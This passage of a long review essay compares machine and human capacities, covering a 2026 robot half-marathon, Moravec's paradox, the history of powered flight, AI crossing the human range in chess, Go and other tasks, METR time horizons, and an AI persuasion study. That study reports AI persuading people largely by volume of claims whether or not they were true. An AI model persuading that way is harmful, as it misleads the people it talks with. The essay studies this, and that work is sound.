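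The comparison also undermines Christiano's row for locomotion. Walking is one of the things the human body does best, but *Ranger*, a walking robot, covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single battery charge and used half as much energy as a person would for the same weight and distance. The track was smooth, however, and Burden and colleagues note that a small rock could have tripped the robot. Horses, by contrast, keep running while they grow to 20 times their birth weight, and many lizards and insects can shed a limb and escape.

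### The Beijing half-marathon

Two years after the review, a robot beat the human world record for the half-marathon. On 19 April 2026, more than 100 humanoid robots took part in a half-marathon in Beijing. *Lightning*, built by the Chinese smartphone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon the month before.

| Runner | Time | Average speed |
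|---|---|---|
| *Tiangong Ultra*, the fastest robot in 2025 | 2:40:42 | 7.9 km/h |
| Zhao Haijie, fastest man in Beijing in 2026 | 1:07:47 | 18.7 km/h |
| Jacob Kiplimo, world record | 57:20 | 22.1 km/h |
| *Lightning*, steering itself | 50:26 | 25.1 km/h |
| Another Honor robot, under remote control | 48:19 | 26.2 km/h |

Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 21 robots finished the first race, a year earlier, and that many fell over, spun out of control or had their heads come off. The best time fell by more than two thirds in that year.

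A remote-controlled robot finished first in the 2026 Beijing half-marathon, but the scoring rules favoured robots that navigated autonomously. About 40 percent of the robots did, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). The robots ran in their own lane beside the human runners, so they didn't have to avoid people. In the last stretch, a robot named *Lightning* hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up. CBS News' *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that another robot broke apart in a fall and was taken away on a stretcher.

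*Lightning* clearly won on peak performance. It also steered itself, a small step towards self-sufficiency, but it did not get up by itself, and it depends on Honor for electricity and repairs. We can't tell from these reports whether it was more efficient than Kiplimo, because they don't include its energy use or whether anyone changed its battery. The race also didn't test versatility much, since the robots only had to follow a road set aside for them.

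The designers built *Lightning* for running. It stands about 168 centimetres tall, with legs of roughly 90 centimetres that imitate those of elite athletes, and a liquid-cooling system that Honor developed mostly in-house. Heat limits how long a motor can work hard, as Burden and colleagues note, and it limits muscles too. Making the legs, motors and cooling work together for one purpose is a narrow form of integration. In their review, Burden and colleagues also asked how a runner copes with mud, rubble, sharp turns and injuries, none of which mattered much in Beijing.

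The roboticist Alan Fern, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the result owed more to Chinese hardware manufacturing than to any great scientific advance. He may be right, but the result is still relevant to the historical argument because better manufacturing was also a large part of how steam engines and cars improved.

### Hands and Moravec's paradox

Running on a road means repeating nearly the same movement thousands of times, but hands have more varied work. Each table a person clears has different things on it. They may have to recognise a glass half hidden behind a bowl, pick it up firmly enough not to drop it but gently enough not to break it, and notice if it is wet.

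Small differences between objects have kept people working in factories that already have many robots. Cotra wrote in 2020 that tying knots, gluing and folding had been hard to automate with traditional methods, because the objects vary slightly each time. A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed movement very accurately, which helps only if the cloth or string is always in the same place. People have many more touch sensors than robots usually do, which helps them feel when something slips and adjust their grip.

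By 2026, companies were selling humanoid robots. The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in the previous year, according to a report by the research firm Omdia cited by the Associated Press. It is harder to establish how much useful work these robots do, and neither the sales figures nor the race shows that a robot can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. The race's organisers spoke of potential uses in manufacturing, logistics and emergencies, but Fern said it was much less obvious how winning a half-marathon translates into productivity.

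The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. The idea that skills easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to program than abstract reasoning. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has produced large parts of the brain that do this without conscious effort. Picking up a glass feels simple only because we are unaware of the calculations involved. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are not yet very good at it and notice how hard it is.

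Moravec's paradox is a useful warning against judging a task by how hard it feels, but it doesn't always hold. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, so it goes unremarked. Running on two legs was once a good example of the paradox, because any healthy child could do it and robots could not, but robots have since closed the gap on prepared roads. Moravec's explanation suggests that such skills will take longer to build, but it doesn't imply that machines will never have them.

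Robots' lack of versatility also complicates the comparison between bodies and minds. Handling unfamiliar objects takes learning and planning, which are both part of intelligence in the sense used here. If Burden and colleagues are right that the parts of a robot are mostly good enough, then much of the body's remaining advantage comes from the brain that controls it. Even clearing a table takes both the physical and the intellectual capacities that Turing wanted to keep apart. Robots' lack of versatility is therefore some evidence against the idea that machines have already surpassed people physically and have only mental abilities left to match, because part of what robots still lack in the physical world is intelligence.

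### What step 1 can claim

Step 1 is that machines have exceeded human physical capacities. Measured by peak performance, this was already true of most abilities that someone had paid to improve in machines, and it is now true of running a half-marathon on two legs.

Whether bodies or machines are more efficient depends on the job and on whether the comparison includes the energy needed to build them. Electric motors waste less energy than muscles, and the robot *Ranger* walked more efficiently than a person. But dialysis machines use much more energy than kidneys, and tissue takes far less energy to build than most devices that replace it.

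Step 1 is false of any single machine when it comes to versatility. It is closer to true of machines taken together, because a household with a car, a washing machine and a drill can do many things that a person without tools cannot. But somebody has to choose the right machine for each job, carry it there and switch it on. Until machines can do that for themselves, the collection's versatility depends on its owner.

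Animals are far more self-sufficient than machines. An animal grows from a single cell, repairs many of its own injuries and carries everything it needs to reproduce apart from food and, usually, a mate. Machines are faster to produce. A person takes almost twenty years to grow up, while a large car factory can finish a car about every minute. But the factory needs mines, power stations and thousands of workers, so machines still depend on people, much as Samuel Butler described.

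## Flight: how a machine can exceed an animal without copying it

Writers on AI compare it with flight more often than with any other physical ability. People knew from birds that flight was possible long before engineers managed it, much as we now know from brains that intelligence is possible. Aircraft have no feathers and don't flap, but they fly faster than any bird and carry far more. Flight may show that a machine can exceed an animal at what the animal does best while copying very little of it.

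### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, published "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" in the magazine The Independent on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History. Samuel Langley's flying machine had fallen into the Potomac River on take-off two weeks earlier, and Wilbur and Orville Wright flew eight weeks after the article appeared.

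Newcomb reprinted the essay, with some passages from another magazine, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He argued that the success of past inventions depended on certain conditions, and that a forecaster should check whether those conditions hold in the new case. He was answering a view, described at the start of the essay, that closely resembles the argument about AI. On that view, people already travel over oceans that no animal can cross and send messages around the earth, so human ingenuity can surely match a small bird that flies with no knowledge of natural law, and people will soon fly.

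Newcomb thought the flight of birds didn't show that a machine could carry a person. A bird has its own brain, whereas a flying machine has to carry a man, who adds 150 pounds of dead weight. No engine worked like muscle. Only speed keeps an aeroplane up, so he couldn't see how a pilot would stop without falling. A steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives, but he expected any breakdown in the air to be fatal.

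Newcomb's most serious objection concerned size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed. He imagined one that fitted in a watch case and could carry a button, and he doubted that a machine of any size could carry a person.

The geometry is correct, but lift also depends on speed:

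lift = ½ × density of air × wing area × (speed)² × a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle.

The doubled machine can therefore stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. The power it needs for level flight is

power = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio,

where the lift-to-drag ratio is the lift that the aircraft gets for each unit of air resistance. Eight times the weight at 1.4 times the speed takes about 11 times the power. If the engine has grown with everything else, it weighs eight times as much, so it must produce 1.4 times as much power per kilogram.

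Newcomb's law sets no fixed limit on size, but it means that larger aircraft need engines that produce more power for their weight. Newcomb knew most of what he needed to reach this conclusion, since he explains in the same essay that a plane can carry any weight if it goes fast enough. But he wrote only about steam and electric power, and he expected larger engines to produce less power for their weight.

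Newcomb allowed that a great discovery, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity, might make long-distance flight possible. Without one, he thought, the claim that people would never fly long distances was as well proven as any physical fact. He also compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted since antiquity before proving it impossible.

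### What the Wrights had to solve

In a lecture to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought other inventors had made good progress on wings and engines, which left balance and steering as the main obstacle.

He was too optimistic about the wings. The brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small model wings. They used the measurements to design a better glider, which they flew hundreds of times in 1902.

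The Wright brothers had to stop their machine from rolling over when a gust lifted one side. Wilbur had watched buzzards and believed they recovered their balance by twisting their wingtips. The brothers ran cables to their machine's wings so that the pilot could twist the wings in opposite directions, which increased the lift on one side and reduced it on the other. They also added a movable rudder, because the side with more lift also had more drag and pulled the machine off course.

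The engine was less original. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a petrol engine that produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms. That is roughly 9 grams per watt, about the same as the Mercedes car engine of 1900. On 17 December 1903, the longest of the brothers' four flights lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres.

How much the Wright brothers owed to birds is debatable. *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, an essay that likens AI to brains and planes to birds, emphasises that the Wrights studied birds for a long time and that this contributed to simple models of lift and new gliders. In old age, Orville Wright played this down, recalling that the brothers had usually worked out a principle first and then checked whether birds used it.

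They left out a great deal. A bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward, which is why it has to flap. The Wrights, like some inventors before them, used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. This let them use an engine that turned a shaft instead of the artificial muscle that Newcomb thought was missing.

### Kokotajlo's engines

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, uses this history in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) to criticise a common reason for thinking that advanced AI is far off. He imagines an optimist in the late nineteenth century who believes that flight depends mainly on the power and weight of engines. The optimist expects a flying machine within a few years after engines match bird muscle in power per kilogram. A sceptic objects that birds flap, that nobody knows how they soar or steer, and that evolution took billions of generations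 to produce them.

Kokotajlo's modern optimist makes the same argument about neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells. The optimist takes size and training time as the key variables, and so expects human-level AI within a few years of the first affordable network that is as large as a brain and trains for the equivalent of a human lifetime. A modern sceptic points to everything brains do that neural networks don't, such as learning from very little data.

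Kokotajlo argues that the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence for the sceptic, because evolution would have made it complex even if a much simpler design could do the same job. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and make its owner less mobile, so evolution had to find clever ways to save space. It couldn't give animals ten times as long to learn either, since many would die before they grew up. In terms of probability,

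odds that AI is near, given a complex brain = odds before considering the brain × (probability of a complex brain if AI is near ÷ probability of a complex brain if AI is far off).

If a complex brain is about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

Kokotajlo writes that a better objection would have to show that AI needs some particular property of the brain, and that engineers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches one about learning from little data. It argues that an AI running a company can't learn by making thousands of expensive mistakes, that decades of research haven't made machines learn as quickly as people, and that larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. He calls this a good argument but is not persuaded. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly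 that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds, or that control would take decades to solve.

To check the history, Kokotajlo hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of engines, mostly from before 1910. Their graph shows the power-to-weight ratio of engines rising steadily and reaching that of bird muscle around the time of the first flight. He had guessed this before seeing any data, which makes it more impressive than a pattern found afterwards. He infers that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

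Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam engine weights are for whole locomotives, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this would change the overall picture, and he is probably right, because engines improved so much over the period that a twofold error would move the crossing point by only some years.

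The failures of other inventors matter more, because they suggest that engines weren't the only constraint. Langley's engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed little more than the Wrights', so it had about four times the power-to-weight ratio, the measure that Kokotajlo considers decisive. His machine crashed in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Newcomb also mentions an 1894 experiment in which the inventor Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine ran along a track until it began to rise. Engines were apparently good enough to lift a machine some years before anyone could control one. Still, the delay was about a decade at most, short compared with the centuries that people had spent trying to fly.

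Kokotajlo says flight is only "weak evidence" that AI will arrive once networks match the brain in size and training. He is much more confident that the brain's complexity is a poor argument against that prediction.

### An albatross, a jumbo jet and a solar plane

Aircraft easily beat birds in speed and load, but efficiency is harder to compare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals and nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). The main measure was mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). A score of 2 means that one joule moves two kilograms one metre, or one kilogram two metres. The mass includes the whole animal or aircraft and any cargo.

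AI Impacts added a solar-powered aircraft, the Airbus Zephyr S, in October 2022 and left the other figures unchanged.

| Flier | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
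| Airbus Zephyr S, added in 2022 | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The original version concluded that evolution beats engineers, because the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the Boeing 747-400, the best machine on the list. The updated version concludes that engineers are ahead by a factor of about fifty, but this reversal depends entirely on the Zephyr.

*Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) counts only one battery charge for a flight that took many. It calculates that the aircraft's 24 kilograms of batteries, at 435 watt-hours per kilogram, store about 37,600 kilojoules. It then divides the flight's 56,000 kilometres by this energy and multiplies by the aircraft's mass of 75 kilograms to get 111.7 kg·m/J. But the Zephyr recharges from sunlight so that it can keep flying at night, as Airbus explains in *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*.

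It also says the flight lasted 26 days, but according to the US Army article it quotes, that was roughly the previous record, and the new flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the Zephyr emptied its battery every night, it used 62 charges, which reduces its score to about 1.8 kg·m/J. If it used the same amount of energy again during the day, the score is about 0.9. These estimates are rough, because the battery may not have emptied every night, but they are close to the scores of the 747 and the albatross.

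Physics gives another reason to doubt the original figure. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 loses one metre of height for every 20 metres it glides. *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia, calculates that such an aircraft needs about 0.5 joules to move each kilogram one metre, or 2 kg·m/J. A score of 111.7 would require a ratio of about 1,100 even if no energy were wasted, whereas the best gliders reach about 70.

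The albatross also gets much of its energy for flight from the wind. Fernandez, in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divides a speed of 12 metres a second by an energy use of 50 watts, which gives 240 metres per kilojoule, then multiplies by a body mass of 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms to get a range of scores. The 50 watts include only energy from the bird's metabolism, not from the wind. Muscles turn at most about a quarter of their energy into motion, so reaching even the lowest score in still air would require a lift-to-drag ratio of about 55, far more than an albatross has.

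The 747 gets nearly all of its energy from fuel. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020) uses 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre and a mass between the aircraft's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight. The jet's energy efficiency is within a factor of eight of the albatross's, and it flies about twenty times as fast. Both versions of the comparison leave out energy from the wind and the sun, so neither shows whether evolution or engineering produces the more efficient flier.

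Comparing energy use by distance alone is even less informative. A monarch butterfly can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, according to *Flights of wonder*, a blog post about the project. But a butterfly weighs less than a gram, so it needs less energy than an airliner full of passengers.

AI Impacts describes both comparisons as weak evidence, because the sample is small and nobody designed these aircraft purely to do well on its measures. But one result does support Kokotajlo, because the Wright Flyer flew even though it needed roughly fifty times as much energy as an albatross to move a kilogram one metre.

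### Which quantity matters for intelligence

Before building an aircraft, an engineer who knew its weight, speed and drag could use a formula to calculate how powerful its engine had to be. Nobody has an equivalent formula that takes a neural network's size and training time and gives the probability that it can run a company or make a scientific discovery.

Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic who objects that nobody knows what the key variables for AI are. He admits in an appendix that he hasn't explained why they should be size and training time, or even what "key variable" means. He does argue that larger networks generally perform better, and that having more of a key variable makes the design problem easier. For example, with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown in very crude machines. But he says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed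 even with such an engine.

Experts in 1903 disagreed about the key variables for flight, as experts now do about those for intelligence, so the two cases are more alike than they look in hindsight. Newcomb worried most about size, Wilbur Wright had singled out control, and Langley had put enormous effort into his engine. Disagreement about intelligence therefore doesn't show that AI is far off, but it does make the date harder to predict, because a forecaster can't tell when engineers will reach a threshold without knowing what to measure.

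Kokotajlo would like someone to study more cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature. If flight turned out to be typical, he would count that as strong evidence that AI will arrive soon. For now, flight is only one case, and people know it well because it succeeded.

### Did people ever achieve general flight?

A kingfisher can hover over a stream, dive for a fish, land on a thin branch and raise chicks that will do the same. No aircraft can do all of that. One could therefore say that engineers have built many specialised flying machines but never a general one, and that AI may likewise surpass people at many tasks without matching the whole range of human intelligence.

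The usual reply to the objection that aircraft can't do everything birds do is that people wanted transport, not artificial birds. An airline doesn't need an aircraft that catches fish. Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) mocks the objection, and people who define intelligence by whatever humans happen to do, in an essay supposedly by a bird, Professor Roger Puffin. He defines true flight as movement through the air on flapping, feathered wings, which excludes bats and insects. A machine achieves it only if it passes the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it is a bird.

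The reply works well for abilities that have little to do with flying. Digesting fish and breeding are useful to a kingfisher, but a machine can fly without doing either. Landing on a branch in a gust is different, because it is part of flying and most aircraft do it badly. Anyone who says that a machine lacks general intelligence should likewise distinguish abilities that are part of intelligence from those that people merely happen to have.

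But the reply is weaker for AI, because versatility is part of what people want from it. An airline can buy one aircraft for long routes and another for short ones, and pilots decide where each one goes. A company that wants an artificial researcher needs it to handle problems nobody foresaw. Kokotajlo points out that AI could still transform the world without matching people at everything, for example by speeding up research, but such a system might not count as a superintelligence.

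*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025), a conference paper on whether AI should think like people, takes a different lesson from aviation. It accepts that intelligence may not require human-like thinking, but raises the problem of how people could then predict what an AI will do or make sure it shares their values. It recommends human-like designs where people need to understand or work with the system, and other designs elsewhere. The Wrights didn't face this problem when they abandoned flapping, because their machine had no goals and one of the brothers was always steering.

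## Mental tasks in which machines have already passed people

Machines have also passed people at mental tasks, beginning with arithmetic. These cases bear directly on step 3 of the argument, that machines can have intelligence and that intelligence can exceed the human level, while engines and aircraft are evidence about minds only by analogy.

### When computers were people

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who calculated for a living. During the Second World War, the US Army employed many of them, mostly women, to work out the paths of artillery shells. One path took a skilled person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. ENIAC, the electronic machine that the Army unveiled in 1946, took about 30 seconds, making it roughly 2,400 times as fast.

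Machines went from roughly human speed at multiplication to far beyond it in about two years. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer of 1944, took about six seconds to multiply two long numbers, not much faster than a quick operator with a desk calculator. ENIAC took about three thousandths of a second.

ENIAC's lead was much smaller in energy efficiency. It drew about 150 kilowatts, so each path took 4.5 megajoules. A person at a desk uses roughly 100 watts of food energy, or about 7 megajoules in 20 hours. ENIAC was less versatile than the people it replaced, because its operators could spend days resetting switches and cables for a new kind of problem. The Army chose ENIAC's first six programmers from its human computers. As late as 1962, the astronaut John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson, a NASA mathematician, to check the electronic computer's figures for his orbit by hand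 before he flew.

The B200 chip does 900 trillion calculations a second, about nine quadrillion times the rate of a person who does one every ten seconds. By comparison, the largest steam turbine has 17.5 million times the power of a person. But arithmetic, unlike games, only requires following fixed rules, with none of the learning or planning that intelligence involves.

### From beginner to champion

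The *human range* on a task is the span from a beginner to the best person in the world. Computers took about 49 years to cross it in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

Chess has a good scale for this purpose. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400)),

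where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A beginner's rating is about 800. The highest human rating that AI Impacts found was 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Against Carlsen, the formula gives the beginner about six points in a million games.

The starting date is less well supported than the end date. It comes from a chart by Hans Moravec, who gave a 1957 program a chess rating of about 800 without citing a source. Another unsourced chart has a machine above 1000 in about 1950. For the end date, AI Impacts chose 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers. It didn't choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating. Counting from 1957 to 1997 would still give 40 years.

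*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Early programs rarely played in tournaments, so Grace relied on informed guesses that they were better than human beginners by 1987. In May 2017, AlphaGo won a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. That October, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, or odds of about 8 to 1. If odds multiply, as Elo ratings assume, the new version would have been at least Ke Jie's equal even if the May version had only an 11 percent chance of beating him in any one game.

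Programs that classify photographs went from passing untrained people to passing trained ones in three years. The test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in which an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses matches the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the untrained level at 19 percent errors, the median for five people, who were the researchers themselves and some friends. It sets the trained level at 5.1 percent, the error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories for an earlier paper. A program passed the untrained level in 2012 with 15.3 percent errors, and another passed the trained level in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

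Nobody trains from childhood to label photographs, so the best possible human score on ImageNet is unknown. If someone had, the three years might have been longer. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an informal study of five kinds of task, treats an error rate of 5.1 percent as average rather than expert human performance. It requires half that rate for a superhuman result, and so dates the superhuman level to 2017.

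The same study finds that AI took 18 years to go from better-than-average to unbeatable play in limit poker, a version with fixed bets. In draughts, AI took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). In StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

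| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, about 1998 | High professional, about 2019 | 21 |
| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

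### Does progress slow near the human level?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow. The blog Slate Star Codex explains his view that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that reached the average human level might therefore pass Einstein almost immediately. The table is evidence against this for individual skills, since machines usually took decades to cross the human range.

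Machines can take a long time to cross the range of human ability even if their progress doesn't slow, because the range itself may be wide. In chess, the best program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3558. The Swedish ratings come mainly from games between computers, so they may not match the human scale exactly, but they give no sign that the human level was an obstacle. For a while after computers beat the champion, a person and a computer playing together could still do better than either alone.

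Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015, but the error rate can't fall below zero. Zero errors is a *task ceiling*, the best result any system could reach, however capable. Draughts programs reached the ceiling for their game in 2007 with perfect play.

A better example of progress slowing comes from medicine. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines programs that diagnose an eye disease from photographs. The programs started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it. Even here, researchers graded both the programs and individual experts against the combined opinion of several experts, which leaves limited room to score above a good expert.

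Slate Star Codex offers several reasons why the human range might be so wide. One is that brains didn't evolve for chess, so a weak player may play close to the worst chess possible, even though the brain is impressive at catching a ball. Another is that people may be so far beyond other animals that there is a lot of room between an average person and a genius.

Some of the blog's readers suggested a simpler reason: people hold contests against machines only when the result is in doubt, and it stays in doubt longer when the human range is wide. Arithmetic, which isn't in the table, supports this explanation, because machines passed people at it so quickly that there was hardly time for a contest. The table also leaves out tasks in which machines had not finished crossing the human range, so it can't give a typical crossing time for mental tasks in general.

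### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

Recent tests are much harder. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched the level's 50 problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

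In the meantime, Epoch AI had released an update that June that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the errors can't account for much of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, 29 were sound, and the best system of 2025 solved only two or three. Astra solved 42 of the corrected 43. That result is hard to place in the human range, because the problems come from different specialised fields and probably no mathematician could solve most of them unaided.

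ARC-AGI-3 has a clearer human baseline. It consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7 percent that September.

That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Whether Astra had caught up with people on these puzzles depends on how much of the harness counts as part of the machine. On the standard harness it was still well behind them, although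 it could solve mathematics problems that almost no one can.

### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Most of the tasks involve software. METR rates the difficulty of each one by how long skilled people take to do it, and then fits a curve to each system's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope).

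The slope describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Length is always measured in human working time, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Such a system can't necessarily do half of what an office worker does in two hours.

METR estimated the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on an older set of tasks.

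METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a system completes nearly every long task in the set, there are too few failures to locate the point at which it would fail half the time, which lies beyond the data. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

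The human times are uncertain too, because some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and others have none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 16 hours could then be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37. At one doubling every four months, that error equals about five months of progress. It matters little for the trend but a lot for a claim about what one model can do.

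In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend on judgement and much longer tasks, for which the human completion times are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In one new task, AI models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot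 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. Some gap is expected, because METR chose tasks with a clear result. Naam also notes that Anthropic hasn't published data of comparable quality.

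### Out-arguing the debating champions

Persuasion has no correct answers to score, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a policy proposal for the United Kingdom from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

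| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

This study measures the human range much better than five friends labelling photographs. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for luck.

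The AI led largely because it wrote faster. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a persuader could succeed by making many claims, whether or not they were true.

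In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations when the researchers offered participants a second £1 bonus. The experiments tested only typed conversations between strangers. A friend, or a good salesperson in the same room, might do better than the debaters.

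### Two rejected papers

AI did much worse when it had to carry out a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent, an AI system that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer. Because the papers' findings weren't public, the agents couldn't look them up. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

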